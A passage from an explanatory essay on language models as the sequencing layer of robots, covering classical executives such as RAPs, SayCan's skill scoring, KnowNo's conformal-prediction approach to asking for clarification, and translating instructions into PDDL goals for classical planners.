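# Language models as the sequencing layer of robots: choosing skills, writing control code and holding the task goal

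## What a sequencing layer does and why language models took over the job

A robot that clears up a spilled drink has to find a sponge, pick it up, carry it to the table and wipe, and it may have to repeat a step if the sponge slips. Engineers usually build or train a separate controller, called a skill, for each of these steps. Another part of the software chooses which skill to run, sets its parameters (which sponge, which table) and responds when the skill doesn't produce the intended result. Roboticists call this part the sequencing layer, the sequencer or the executive. In the 1990s they wrote it by hand, often in programming languages designed for the purpose. Since 2022 many of them have given the job to a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Such a model can turn an instruction in ordinary language into calls on skills the robot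 already has.

### Why robots acquired a middle layer

Gat, in *On Three-Layer Architectures* (1998), traced the sequencing layer to the shortcomings of two earlier designs. Sense-plan-act was the dominant design until about 1985. Sensor data went into a model of the world, a planner used the model and a goal to decide what to do, and an executor carried out the steps in order, much as a computer runs a program. Nearly all the research went into modelling and planning because researchers underestimated how hard it was to run a finished plan on a real robot. The world could change during planning, and if a step had an unexpected result, the robot carried on with the remaining steps in a situation the planner hadn't foreseen. Gat called the visible symptom "running researcher syndrome", in which someone chases the robot to press its emergency stop after it takes a wrong turn.

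Rodney Brooks's subsumption architecture, introduced in 1986, did without plans. It consisted of layers of simple machines joined by wires, and a higher layer influenced a lower one by overriding the value on one of its wires. Subsumption robots moved quickly and avoided obstacles well. The most capable of them, Herbert, was built to find and fetch soda cans in an office, but Gat knew of no record of it completing a retrieval without a fault. Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, two engineers who tried the method, complained that upper layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, so a small change at the bottom meant redesigning the whole controller.

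Tooth, a small robot finished in 1989, did better by attempting less. It had two microcontrollers with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. It searched for styrofoam cups, gripped them and carried them to a light bulb that served as a beacon. Tooth and a similar outdoor robot, Rocky III, ran many dozens of trials without failing. Their higher layers gave advice to the lower ones without interfering with their internal workings. Neither robot could change its task unless someone rewrote the control program. Gat calls a robot that can change tasks without such a rewrite "taskable". This property matters here because a robot that can only fetch cups can't follow an instruction to do anything else.

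At least three groups then arrived more or less independently at nearly the same solution: a fast feedback controller at the bottom, a slow planner at the top, and a sequencing mechanism to connect them.

### Controller, sequencer, deliberator

Gat explains the choice of three layers by the problems of storing information. Stored information can stop matching the world, but a robot that stores nothing depends entirely on its sensors, and a sonar can stop detecting a wall that is still there. The three-layer design therefore sorts algorithms by what they store. Those in the controller store almost nothing, those in the sequencer store a memory of the past, and those in the planner, which Gat calls the deliberator, store predictions about the future.

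The controller runs feedback loops, such as following a wall or passing through a doorway, fast enough to keep the motion stable. Gat asked that its algorithms "fail cognizantly", meaning that they detect any failure to perform their function. No skill on a real robot can be made to succeed every time, but engineers can aim for one that always detects its failures, so that the layers above can start a recovery. If the gripper misses a can and nothing detects the miss, even a perfect sequencer will go on to the delivery step as if the robot were holding the can.

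Gat defines the sequencer's job as selecting which behaviour the controller should use at a given time and supplying its parameters. Behaviours do not always have their intended outcomes, so the sequencer cannot simply follow a fixed list and must respond to the situation that actually results. In principle, one could store the right behaviour for every state the robot can be in, and with clever encoding this worked in some restricted domains. But a robot often cannot determine which state it is in, especially when something has gone wrong, and a table of states does not account for what the robot has already tried.

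Gat preferred conditional sequencing, which was inspired by the way people follow instructions. A person can carry out a very short instruction despite all sorts of mishaps, and a conditional sequencing language lets the programmer write down that kind of know-how. Besides the usual loops and branches, it has constructs for responding to contingencies and for managing several tasks that run at once and affect each other. Examples are RAPs (Reactive Action Packages), PRS (the Procedural Reasoning System) and Gat's own ESL. ESL treats one outcome of an action as normal and the others as failures, while RAPs and PRS handle all outcomes alike.

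The upper two layers, the sequencer and the deliberator, are separated by speed. The sequencer should not do anything that takes long relative to how fast the robot's surroundings change, which usually rules out searching through possible plans or predicting future states. The deliberator does that work. A component counts as a deliberator if the controller may switch behaviours several times while it computes a result. By this standard, a language model that takes seconds to reply is a deliberator, even when it does the sequencer's job of choosing the next skill and its parameters. This mismatch between speed and role causes much of the engineering trouble in current systems.

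Gat's robot Alfred shows how simple each layer can be when the work is divided well. Alfred was a cylinder twelve inches across with a ring of sonars. In one of its two events at a 1993 robot contest, it had to leave an office through a door that could be in any of three places and that opened only after a minute or more. The sequencer did no planning, but it kept track of which door Alfred was trying. It drove Alfred to the middle of the room, pointed it at one possible door, and switched on a skill that held a heading while avoiding obstacles. If the robot's estimated position showed that it had got out, the sequencer sent it to the finish line. If a time limit passed first, the sequencer tried the next door.

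The other event, delivering coffee in a maze from an unknown starting point, did need a deliberator. Alfred followed walls and the sequencer recorded its turns, while the deliberator compared the sequence of turns with a map until only one position fitted. Alfred came second in the office event and was the only robot to complete the maze, although someone had to tell it when the coffeepot was near because it had no sensor for coffeepots. One person wrote all the contest-specific code in three days. This is roughly what "taskable" meant at the time, since a new task still needed a programmer but not a new robot architecture.

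### A goal that one can read

The robot's goal is easier to see in RAPs than in any other classical sequencing language. *An Investigation into Reactive Planning in Complex Domains* (Firby, 1987) describes a RAP as an independent entity that pursues a goal at execution time, in competition with many others. The language later became the middle tier of 3T, an architecture named for its three tiers. *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents* (Bonasso, Firby and colleagues, 1997) explains 3T through the example of an imaginary repair robot on a space station.

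The robot's planner has listed four tasks for one location: navigate to camera-site-1, attach there, unload a repaired camera, and detach. For the navigation task, the planner selects a RAP whose success clause is `(at robot camera-site-1)`. The sequencer activates the skills that move the robot, along with a monitor that checks whether the end of the docking arm is within a set tolerance of the site. When it is, the system adds `(at robot camera-site-1)` to the sequencer's memory. This makes the success clause true, so the RAP ends, and the planner marks the task complete and moves on to the next one.

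Bonasso and colleagues printed the RAP for attaching in full. Here it is with comments added after the semicolons:

```
(define-rap (attach-at-site ?thesite)
  (succeed (docked ?thesite))              ; success clause: the state sought
  (method                                  ; one way to bring it about
    (context (ferrous-hull ?thesite))      ; applies if a magnet will hold
    (task-net (sequence                    ; steps, in order
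      (t1 (approach-site ?thesite))        ; go to the place
      (t2 (magnetically-attach ?thesite)   ; switch on the magnet
        (wait-for (docked ?thesite))))))   ; pause for a signal from the skills
  (method                                  ; another way
    (context (not (ferrous-hull ?thesite))) ; applies if a magnet will not hold
    (task-net (sequence                    ; again in order
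      (t1 (approach-site ?thesite))        ; same opening step
      (t2 (grip-attach ?thesite)           ; use the gripper instead
        (wait-for (docked ?thesite)))))))  ; same signal
```

An earlier paper of the same title by Bonasso, Kortenkamp and colleagues (1995) describes what happens when this runs. The RAP interpreter, a program that cycles continuously through an agenda of current goals, picks the method whose context holds and sends messages that switch on its skills. It also switches on an event, a special skill that only reports when docking has occurred. If nothing else is on the agenda, the interpreter keeps cycling until the report arrives. A rule then adds the proposition that the robot has docked to memory, which matches the success clause, and the RAP terminates successfully. The planner also uses success clauses to find a RAP for each of its steps, searching for one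 whose clause matches the step's purpose. If the library has none, the designers get an error when they define the step.

Some robots did not need the planner. At the University of Chicago, a robot called Chip cleaned trash from the floor using only skills and RAPs. Over many trials, it picked up hundreds of pieces and ran for several hours without difficulty. The middle layer could therefore run a long task by itself, provided that someone had written the task down.

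The interpreter checks the success clause against the sequencer's memory, which is only as reliable as the signals it receives from the skills. *Interfacing the RAP System to Real-Time Control* (Firby, 1993) gives the example of grasping a cup. A robot may wrap its hand around the cup, pinch the rim or use the handle. Touch sensors in the palm might confirm a wrap and sensors in the fingertips a pinch, so no single hardware test can confirm that "the cup is in hand". Firby wanted each group of skills to signal when it had reached its goal, to hold that state until the sequencer was ready with the next group, and to signal when it was stuck or drifting away from the goal. Firby admitted that designing a useful set of such groups was "a black art". Programmers usually added a timeout, a crude way to guarantee some signal. Firby listed eight states in which a RAP task could end. Only one was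 success, and the others included running out of time, finding no applicable method and repeating a futile loop.

### The three roles of a task goal

A task goal specifies the state that the robot's current activity is meant to bring about, here a robot docked at the site. It also guides the choice of the next step, since approaching the site makes sense only if the robot is meant to dock there, and it determines when the robot should stop.

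In a RAP, an engineer can read all three from a single structure. The success clause specifies the goal and stops the activity once the clause becomes true. The methods listed under it, each with the context in which it applies, supply the next step.

The differences between the three matter when conditions change during a task, even though the three sit close together in the code. *Declarative & Procedural Goals in Intelligent Agent Systems* (Winikoff, Padgham and colleagues, 2002) illustrates this with a hungry cat. The cat knows there is food on the table and plans to jump onto a chair and from there to the table. Someone moves the chair, so the cat sets out by way of a shelf, finds food on the shelf, and eats it there. It then has no reason to go on to the table, even though the plan has a step left. Suppose instead that the person had moved the food. Every step of the cat's plan would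 succeed, but the cat would end up on an empty table, still hungry.

Winikoff and colleagues wrote such a goal as Goal(s, P, f), which means to achieve the condition s using the set of plans P, and fail if the condition f becomes true. For the cat, s is being where food is, P is the set of ways of finding and reaching food, and f is there being no food anywhere. Execution stops if s or f becomes true, even halfway through a plan. If a plan ends and neither is true, the agent keeps the goal and tries again. Whether the goal succeeds is therefore independent of whether any particular plan does.

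Winikoff and colleagues proposed the formula to fix a problem they saw in working agent systems of the time, including PRS, which mostly treated a goal as a procedure or as an event that triggers one. This made the systems fast, but a system that holds only the procedure cannot check whether it has achieved its goal. RAPs and similar systems therefore had a readable success test that not every classical executive shared.

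### What programmers could not write down

The classical executives worked, but only on tasks their libraries covered. Elsaesser and Slack (1993), in *Integrating Deliberative Planning in a Robot Architecture*, explain that the RAP system is quick because it looks up stored solutions instead of searching for new ones, and that it reports a failure if the library holds no solution to a task. Their example is a RAP for opening a door, which succeeds when the clause `(not (closed ?currentdoor))` is true. If the door is unlocked, the robot turns the knob and pulls. If it is locked, the robot fetches a sledgehammer and pounds until the door is no longer closed.

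That was presumably a joke, but the clause is true of a demolished door as well as an open one. Nothing in the RAP records that people want to keep their doors, that a door may be locked for a reason, or that one could ask for the key. A programmer can add any one of these facts as a further condition or method, but nobody managed to add in advance all the everyday knowledge that bears on an arbitrary request in a household or office. Instructions posed a similar problem. *Physical Agentic AI* (Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues, 2026) says that classical executives assumed every action they received came from a closed vocabulary. The command `pick(red_cup)` could fail because the cup was out of reach, but it always referred to a skill the robot had, unlike a request such as "Could you tidy up a bit before my parents come?"

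Language models largely supply what earlier sequencing layers lacked. They accept open-ended instructions, and their training text contains a great deal about sponges, spills, doors and parents. Chen, Schott and Zhong (2026) give essentially this reason in *TypeGo*: robots now have many working skills, hard-coded task logic does not scale to the open world, and a language model has the common sense to compose the skills into a plan.

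The models had no information about the particular robot or the room it was in. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022), which introduced the SayCan system, gives the example of a request for help with a spilled drink. A language model may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is reasonable advice for a person but useless to a robot that cannot operate one or has none in sight. When asked how a robot would bring someone an apple, a model may answer that the robot could go to a nearby store and buy one. Even a list of the robot's skills is not enough to choose the right next step, which also depends on whether an apple is in view and whether the robot is already holding it.

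### Skills, scores and probabilities

To connect the two sides, Ahn and colleagues described a skill as having three parts. The policy is the learned controller that turns camera images into motion. The description is a short phrase, such as "find a sponge". The affordance function estimates how likely the robot is to complete the skill from the current state if asked to. They write this probability as $p(c_\pi \mid s, \ell_\pi)$, where $\ell_\pi$ is the description of skill $\pi$, $s$ is the current state of the robot and its surroundings, and $c_\pi$ is the event that the skill completes successfully.

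The estimate comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. A value function predicts the total reward that will follow from a given state. Suppose an attempt earns a reward of 1 at the end if the skill succeeded and 0 if it did not, and later rewards count as much as earlier ones. If the chance of success is $p$, the expected reward is $1 \times p + 0 \times (1-p) = p$, so the value function gives the skill's probability of success. This indicates what the robot can do in its current situation. "Pick up the apple" gets a high value when the robot is looking at a counter with an apple on it, but no picking skill gets a high value when the robot is crossing an empty stretch of floor.

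This differs from the classical arrangement in two ways. First, a line of code defines success in a RAP, whereas here human raters judged it from videos, and an attempt counted as successful if two out of three agreed that it was. Nobody can read the raters' criteria from the value function. Second, the value function estimates the chance of success before the skill starts, whereas Gat asked for the robot to detect a failure after it happens. A robot may accurately estimate its chances of grasping a can and still be unable to tell that a particular grasp missed.

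The remaining piece is a way to get a choice out of a language model without letting it say whatever it likes. People mostly meet these models as generators of text: the model assigns a probability to every possible next word, the software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats. But the same probabilities allow a different use. Given a fixed phrase, one can ask how probable the model finds it as a continuation. For "find a sponge" after some instruction, the calculation is

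$$p(\text{find a sponge} \mid \text{instruction}) = p(\text{find} \mid \text{instruction}) \times p(\text{a} \mid \text{instruction, find}) \times p(\text{sponge} \mid \text{instruction, find a}).$$

Doing this for the description of every skill in the library gives each skill a score, and a trip to the store can never be chosen because it is not on the list. Scoring thus restores the closed vocabulary that Liu and colleagues found in classical executives, while still allowing open-ended instructions. Free generation does not guarantee that the output matches a skill on the list unless something else enforces it. Ahn and colleagues found that even with carefully chosen examples in the prompt, a model that writes freely sometimes proposes actions the robot does not have, or words them so that software cannot easily split them into steps.

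A language-model score estimates how useful a skill would be for the task, while a value function estimates whether the robot can carry it out from its current state, so neither can replace the other. "Pick up the sponge" may be the obvious next step for cleaning a spill even when the sponge is in another room. A robot standing in front of an apple can probably pick it up, even if nobody asked for it.

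Engineers who build such systems in 2026 still describe them in the older terms. Chen and colleagues say the three-layer architecture inspired their hierarchy, in which language models drive both the deliberator and the sequencer. Liu and colleagues trace the sequencing layer to its later form, the "task executive", in software frameworks such as SMACH, FlexBE and behavior trees, and write that their own system extends this line rather than replacing it. The claim that these systems descend from the older ones seems right as far as the division of labour goes.

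It is less clear what language models have inherited from earlier sequencing layers in how they handle goals. A programmer specified each RAP's goal, methods and stopping test before the robot ran it. A request such as "I spilled my drink, can you help?" doesn't specify how to tell when the task is done or give a method, such as wiping up the spill with a sponge.

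## Settling what the instruction asks for

The instruction "place the bowl in the microwave" is probably clear enough, unless there are two bowls on the counter and one of them is metal. The sequencing layer needs a definite aim before it can choose a skill or its parameters. Engineers get from the instruction to that aim in three ways. The language model can silently pick an interpretation and start the first step, the robot can ask the person, or the model can translate the instruction into a formal goal and leave a conventional planning program to work out how to reach it.

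### When an instruction is ambiguous

Whether an instruction is ambiguous depends on the robot's surroundings as well as the wording. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) calls an instruction ambiguous if at least one step of the plan leaves several choices open in the current environment and a wrong choice could have undesirable consequences. "Pick up the cup" is ambiguous only when the kitchen has several cups. The dataset pairs 1,000 ambiguous kitchen instructions with clear versions of the same request. In one pair, set in a kitchen with a ceramic mug and a glass one, the clear version asks for coffee in a ceramic mug, while the ambiguous version asks only for coffee in a mug.

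Ivanova and colleagues sorted the pairs by how they think a robot should respond. In 42% of them, the answer depends on someone's preference, as with the mugs, and the robot should always ask. In another 42.5%, common sense is enough, or nearly so. For example, bread goes in the toaster, and vegetables need washing before going into a salad. They cite the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation, which hold that speakers leave out what a cooperative listener can work out, so anyone who wants unwashed vegetables should say so. The remaining 15.5% concern safety, such as which plate can go in a microwave, and people are more willing to put up with an obvious question in these cases.

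A robot that asks about everything therefore fails too. *CATWAY* (2026) tests whether robots can tell clear instructions from ambiguous, infeasible and unsafe ones. It borrows pairs from this dataset but drops those that offer a choice between interchangeable pieces of tableware, where a sensible assistant would just take one.

### Interpreting silently

A planner such as SayCan receives the instruction as text and produces a next step. If the model interprets "the bowl" as the plastic one, that choice shows only in the step it produces. Resolving the ambiguity this way takes no one's time and works with almost any wording, and it is what people want when common sense is enough to settle the meaning.

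Acting on the model's best guess works badly when only a person knows the missing information. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) measured this approach as a baseline for a robot that asks. A mobile robot in an office kitchen received deliberately ambiguous instructions, always carried out the option its model rated highest, and completed 51% of its tasks. A robot arm that had to sort toy food to suit a person's tastes, with only some of those tastes given in its prompt, completed 38%.

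Models on their own also tend to accept impossible requests. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 50 planning tasks described in plain language. Ten had no solution, for example because the destination city had lost its only truck. The models recognised this in 32 of 360 attempts at those ten tasks, or 9%. They gave up on a solvable task only once in 1,440 attempts. The models were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and a smaller version of each. None of them reasons at length before answering, so newer models may well do better.

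### Asking: how KnowNo sets its threshold

The easiest way to make a robot ask for clarification is to have the model state whether it is certain. Ren and colleagues tried this, and it did well at some success rates, but the user could not choose the rate. Their own system, KnowNo, lets the user set a maximum error rate, and the robot asks often enough to stay within it.

KnowNo needs a number for how strongly the model favours each possible next step. The probability of a whole phrase is a poor measure because it shrinks with every extra word, however good the step is. KnowNo therefore turns the decision into a multiple-choice question, so that every answer is a single letter. The model receives a prompt containing the objects the robot has detected, the instruction and some examples from other scenes, and writes four different candidate steps, labelled A to D. The program adds E for an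 option not on the list, then has the model answer the question and records the probability of each letter.

These probabilities can't be taken at face value, since a model may give 0.9 to answers that are right half the time. KnowNo corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that makes no assumption about how good the model is. Engineers collect $N$ calibration scenes of the kind the robot will meet and label the correct option in each. If the model gave the correct option in scene $i$ the probability $\hat f_i$, the scene's nonconformity score is $\kappa_i = 1 - \hat f_i$, which is high when the model did badly. For a permitted error rate $\epsilon$, the cut-off $\hat q$ is

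$$\hat q = \text{the } \frac{\lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil}{N} \text{ quantile of } \kappa_1, \ldots, \kappa_N,$$

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. In a new scene the robot keeps every option $y$ whose probability is high enough:

$$C = \{\, y : \hat f(y) \ge 1 - \hat q \,\}.$$

If exactly one option survives, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks.

Suppose there are 100 calibration scenes and the user accepts a 15% error rate. Then $(100+1) \times 0.85 = 85.85$, which rounds up to 86, so $\hat q$ is the 86th smallest of the 100 scores. If that score is 0.62, the threshold is $1 - 0.62 = 0.38$. Now suppose the robot is told to place the bowl in the microwave, and the model gives 0.45 to the plastic bowl, 0.40 to the metal one, and the remaining 0.15 to the other three options combined. Both bowls are above 0.38, so the robot asks which one the person means.

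The rule doesn't depend on how close the model's scores for the two bowls are. If the 86th smallest calibration score had been 0.57, the threshold would have been 0.43, and the robot would have put the plastic bowl in the microwave without asking, although the model barely preferred it. The right answer would then have scored below 0.43 in at most 14 of the 100 calibration scenes, and the user has agreed to accept about that many mistakes. If a stricter user permits only 5% errors, the cut-off moves to the 96th smallest score. This lowers the threshold, so more options pass and the robot asks more often.

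The method works because, if the new scene comes from the same source as the 100 old ones, its nonconformity score is equally likely to fall in any of the 101 places in the combined ordering. The chance that it is no larger than the 86th smallest old score is therefore at least 86/101, or 85.1%, and whenever that happens the correct option is in the set. A poor model has high scores in calibration, which lowers the threshold and makes the robot ask more.

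That figure is an average over possible calibration sets, so the coverage from any one set may be lower. With 100 scenes, the true coverage has a standard deviation of about 3.5 percentage points across sets. Ren and colleagues used 400 scenes and tightened the cut-off until they could be 99% sure that their set would give the promised coverage.

In a task with several steps, the robot's actions affect the scenes it faces later, so the scenes are not independent draws. KnowNo therefore calibrates on whole sequences, scoring each by the lowest probability the model gave to the right option at any step. If that probability clears the threshold, the probabilities at all the other steps do too. This lets the robot apply the same threshold at each step without knowing the later ones, and the error rate covers the whole task.

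### How often the robot asked

A simulated arm moved blocks and bowls in response to instructions with vague nouns ("receptacle"), numbers ("a few blocks") or positions ("next to"). Over 200 trials for each method and setting, KnowNo stayed closest to the 85% target. Simple Set, one of the methods compared, uses the same probabilities but selects options from most to least likely until their total probability passes a chosen level. In the most ambiguous setting, KnowNo needed up to 24% less help than Simple Set for the same success rate.

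On the real robots, Ren and colleagues first adjusted Simple Set so that both methods planned equally well, then compared how much help each needed. The arm sorting toy food had a 75% target and ran 50 trials per method. Under KnowNo, it completed 74% of its tasks and asked for help at 58% of steps, compared with 72% of steps under Simple Set. The kitchen robot had an 85% target. Under KnowNo, it chose an acceptable plan 87% of the time and asked for help in 67% of trials, compared with 81% of trials under Simple Set.

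These are large improvements on the silent baseline, but they required frequent questions. The arm asked at least once in 92% of its trials. The designers had filled the tasks with ambiguities, so a robot in an ordinary home might ask less, though these results don't show that. Swapping in the weaker GPT-3.5, which tended to favour options D and E, left plan success at 87%. The guarantee still held, but the help rate rose to 86% because the person had to make up for the weaker model.

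### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee covers the choice of step. It assumes that the text given to the model lists the right objects and that the robot can carry out whatever it chooses. In the kitchen, 87% of plans were acceptable but only 76% of tasks succeeded. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the calibration scenes resemble those the robot later meets, which may not hold in a new home or with a new user. Labelling takes about 1.5 hours for single-step tasks and four hours for 400 multi-step ones, which is manageable for a laboratory but a lot to ask of a household.

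The error rate is also an average over scenes. A robot that handles every sorting request correctly and gets every microwave request wrong still meets an 85% target, as long as microwave requests make up less than 15% of the total, even though those errors could include microwaving a metal bowl.

Ren and colleagues define a goal mathematically as a set of acceptable final states, which the instruction only partly reveals. The robot never receives that set. It asks only about the next step, so once the person has chosen the plastic bowl, the robot knows which bowl to move but still has no statement of what should be true at the end.

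### Successors to KnowNo

Later work aims for fewer and better questions, and for better probabilities behind them. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model further so that fewer options pass the threshold, and reports smaller sets and fewer requests for help than its baselines. *LLM-based ambiguity detection in natural language instructions for collaborative surgical robots* (2025) applies conformal prediction to the instruction itself. Several language models rate how ambiguous a request is, and the system calibrates the verdict on 40 hand-labelled requests. It can ask the surgeon a question when the verdict is either "ambiguous" or "uncertain".

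The probabilities look like the weakest part of this approach. Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo and two related methods on their kitchen instructions, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two Llama models. Every method struggled, and the team concluded that a model's token probabilities are probably a poor measure of its uncertainty. Conformal prediction can still meet its statistical guarantee with poor probabilities, but only if the robot asks about clear instructions as well as ambiguous ones, which makes its questions a poor sign of ambiguity.

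*CIRRA* (2026) uses no threshold. A language model checks whether each action in the instruction corresponds to exactly one of the robot's skills and whether its location is complete. If not, the robot asks a question and offers a short list of answers limited to skills it has and places it knows. In *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026), the model scores each possible behaviour against the instruction, and a separate prompt produces one polite question that lists the options. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) looks for questions that narrow down an object search quickly and are easy for people to answer, such as questions about an object's colour.

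Some instructions depend on facts that only the user can supply and that common sense can't provide. *OntoPlan* (2026) compared real replies with a fixed automatic reply on ten ambiguous household instructions. When told to put the coffee cups back where they had originally been, the robot succeeded if the user answered "Kitchen on Floor_B" and failed with the automatic reply. To bring "the vase Anna gifted me to my bedroom", it had to ask about the vase and which of four bedrooms was the speaker's.

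### Translating the instruction into a formal goal

Classical planning programs need a complete description of a problem, usually written as two files in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. The domain file defines predicates, such as "at" or "hand-empty", and the available actions, each with its preconditions and effects. The problem file lists the objects, the facts that hold at the start and the goal. The planner then searches for a sequence of actions that leads from the starting facts to a state in which the goal is true. Given enough time, many planners will find a plan if one exists, and some can guarantee an optimal one.

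In *LLM+P*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had a human expert write the PDDL domain file once. For each new request, GPT-4 received an English description and one worked example from the same domain, and wrote the problem file. The planner Fast Downward found the plan, which the model then translated back into English or passed to the robot. The researchers reasoned that language models were bad at planning but good at translation, and that PDDL could be treated as another language.

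In their household demonstration, a robot with one gripper had to move a mustard bottle from the coffee table to the pantry and throw away an empty soup can from the side table. The model wrote this goal:

```
(:goal (and (at mustard-bottle pantry)     ; the bottle is in the pantry
            (at soup-can recycle-bin)))    ; and the can is in the bin
```

Like the success clause of a RAP, the formula describes a state of the world but not how to reach it. It also shows how the instruction was interpreted. The user wanted the can thrown away, and the formula requires it to end up in the recycling bin. Anyone who disagrees with that choice can see it before the robot moves.

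The planner then found a route that GPT-4 missed when it planned by itself. The side table and the bin were on the way to the pantry, so the robot could put the bottle down on the side table, bin the can, pick the bottle up again and continue, at a total cost of 22. GPT-4's plan delivered the bottle first and went back for the can, at a cost of 31.

The contrast was greater on seven standard planning domains with 20 tasks each. Given a worked example, GPT-4 planning alone found a correct plan for 30% of the block-stacking tasks and none of the cocktail-making tasks. LLM+P solved 90% of the block-stacking tasks and all of the cocktail-making tasks.

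Most failures occurred when the model translated the task into a planning problem. Without a worked example, LLM+P solved nothing in any domain. In one of these attempts, at a block-stacking problem, GPT-4 invented the predicate `(empty)` where the domain file had `(arm-empty)`, and it omitted the fact that one block was on the table. Even with an example, LLM+P solved none of the tasks about painting floor tiles. The model's files for those tasks left out how the tiles connected, so the planner could find no route across the floor.

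Errors like these are easy to detect because the planner rejects the file or finds no plan. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) uses such checks in a benchmark of thirteen domains. A validator checks that the file is well formed, Fast Downward checks that it has a solution, and the model gets up to five rounds to make repairs. Neither check can catch a well-formed, solvable file with the wrong goal. If the model had written that the soup can should end up in the pantry, Fast Downward would have found a plan for putting it there.

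### Language models against classical planners

LLM+P rested on the premise that language models can't plan, and in early 2025 this was still largely true of hard problems. In *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?*, Goebel and Zips (2025) gave nine models the PDDL files for 93 problems in five domains. The best two, Claude Sonnet 3.7 in its thinking mode and GPT-o1, each solved 63.4%, while the classical planner Fast Downward solved 97.85%. Most models solved every elevator problem, and the strongest solved every block-stacking problem. But in the domain closest to household robotics, where robots tidy objects in a cluttered space, no model solved more than one of the 19 problems, while Fast Downward solved 17. The models' average planning times ranged from 14 to 160 seconds, slow enough for any of them to count as a deliberator by Gat's standard.

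Newer models have beaten those scores. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new planning tasks for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (since updated with a 2026 model). The tasks covered eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, and some had hundreds of blocks and plans of more than a thousand steps. A program checked every plan. The researchers also ran a version with every name replaced by a random string, which makes no difference to a classical planner but stops a language model from using what it knows about trucks and blocks.

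| Planner or model | Tasks solved of 360, normal names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Scorpion Maidu and DecStar each won a track of the 2023 competition, and Goebel and Zips had run the third planner, Fast Downward in a LAMA configuration. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat all three classical planners on the normal tasks and nearly matched the best of them on the scrambled ones. It solved 44 of 45 sandwich-making tasks while Scorpion Maidu solved 23, but it solved only 16 of 45 planetary rover tasks while Scorpion Maidu solved 31. The planners ran on one processor core with 8 gigabytes of memory and often finished in seconds, while the language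 models needed clusters of specialised chips and far more energy. For a robot that has to replan whenever an action fails, that difference may matter more than solving a dozen more tasks.

Planning a whole task in advance is also easier for a model than choosing actions one at a time. In tests by Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, GPT-4o solved 77.5% of the solvable tasks when it wrote out a complete plan and 40% when it acted step by step, even though it could still have planned before acting. Models working step by step checked the current state before only 7% of their actions. These are again older models, but most language-model planners run a robot step by step.

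These results remove the original argument for LLM+P, but they don't show whether a model can work out what an instruction asks for. Goebel and Zips, and Corrêa and colleagues, gave every model a problem file that already stated the goal. A model that can stack 400 blocks into a specified tower may still be unable to tell which bowl someone meant.

### What a formal goal leaves out

The case for translation now rests on having a goal that people and programs can examine before the robot moves. *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (Sangchai, Boonpun et al., 2025) compared translation with silent interpretation on one robot arm. The language model either wrote the list of subtasks itself or wrote a PDDL problem for the solver Fast Downward. Over 65 trials on 13 tasks, the model working alone succeeded every time, while the PDDL version succeeded 91% of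 the time and failed mainly because of the model's syntax errors. Both versions took about seven seconds a step. In the PDDL version, if the model set an impossible goal, the solver found no plan, so the mistake never reached the robot.

Both versions showed the user the plan before the arm moved, and the user could interrupt with a correction, such as swapping the order of two actions. So even when a model interprets an instruction silently, users can inspect its interpretation if engineers make it write out its steps first. But a list of steps has the weakness that Winikoff and colleagues saw in procedures. If the can bounces out of the bin, a program has no condition to test.

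A formal goal can include only conditions that its domain file has predicates for. The formula for the mustard bottle requires only that the bottle be in the pantry, so a bottle lying on its side with the cap off would satisfy it. If the domain file has no predicate for "upright" or "closed", the model can't add the condition, even when it can predict that people want the bottle stored that way. As with the classical executives, the vocabulary is closed and an expert has to extend it.

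In *EvoPlan*, Nukapotula, Moosavi and colleagues (2026) measured what happens when a request uses words outside the planner's vocabulary. They took 134 simulated household tasks and changed some goal words, so that a goal might call for an object to be "hot" while the robot's actions could only make it "heated". Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 59 tasks whose goal words were still in the domain file and none of the 75 whose words were missing. EvoPlan has a language model match the goal's words to the domain's words, then propose and repair plans until a validator accepts one. It solved 98.5% of the 134 tasks. When the words already matched, a classical planner did as well or better with fewer resources.

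The matching step is itself a small silent interpretation. Nobody would object to matching "hot" to "heated", but a model could as easily match "put away" to "at pantry" for something that belongs in the fridge, and the validator would accept the plan. Unlike in a fully silent system, though, the match is recorded in a line someone can read. That record seems to justify losing a few points of success rate where a wrong reading could do damage, but hardly when the choice is between two identical spoons. Where the missing word stands for a preference, such as which bedroom is "mine", the robot still has to ask.

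## Choosing the next skill by scoring a fixed list

A robot can carry out an instruction without a written goal if it can work out which skill to use next. SayCan (Ahn et al., 2022) chooses the skill at each step by combining a language-model score and an affordance score for every available skill. Several later planners kept this loop but compute the scores differently.

### The loop

In simplified form, the algorithm is:

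```
steps = empty list
repeat
  for each skill in the library
    usefulness  = language-model score of its description,
                  given the instruction and the steps so far
    feasibility = affordance score in the present state
    score       = usefulness * feasibility
  best = the skill with the highest score
  if best is "done", stop
  run best on the robot
  add its description to steps
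```

The prompt presents the task as a dialogue in which a person asks "How would you bring me a coke can?" and the robot's answer begins "I would: 1." The model scores each skill description as a continuation of that text. SayCan adds the selected skill to the answer, writes the next number and scores the whole list again.

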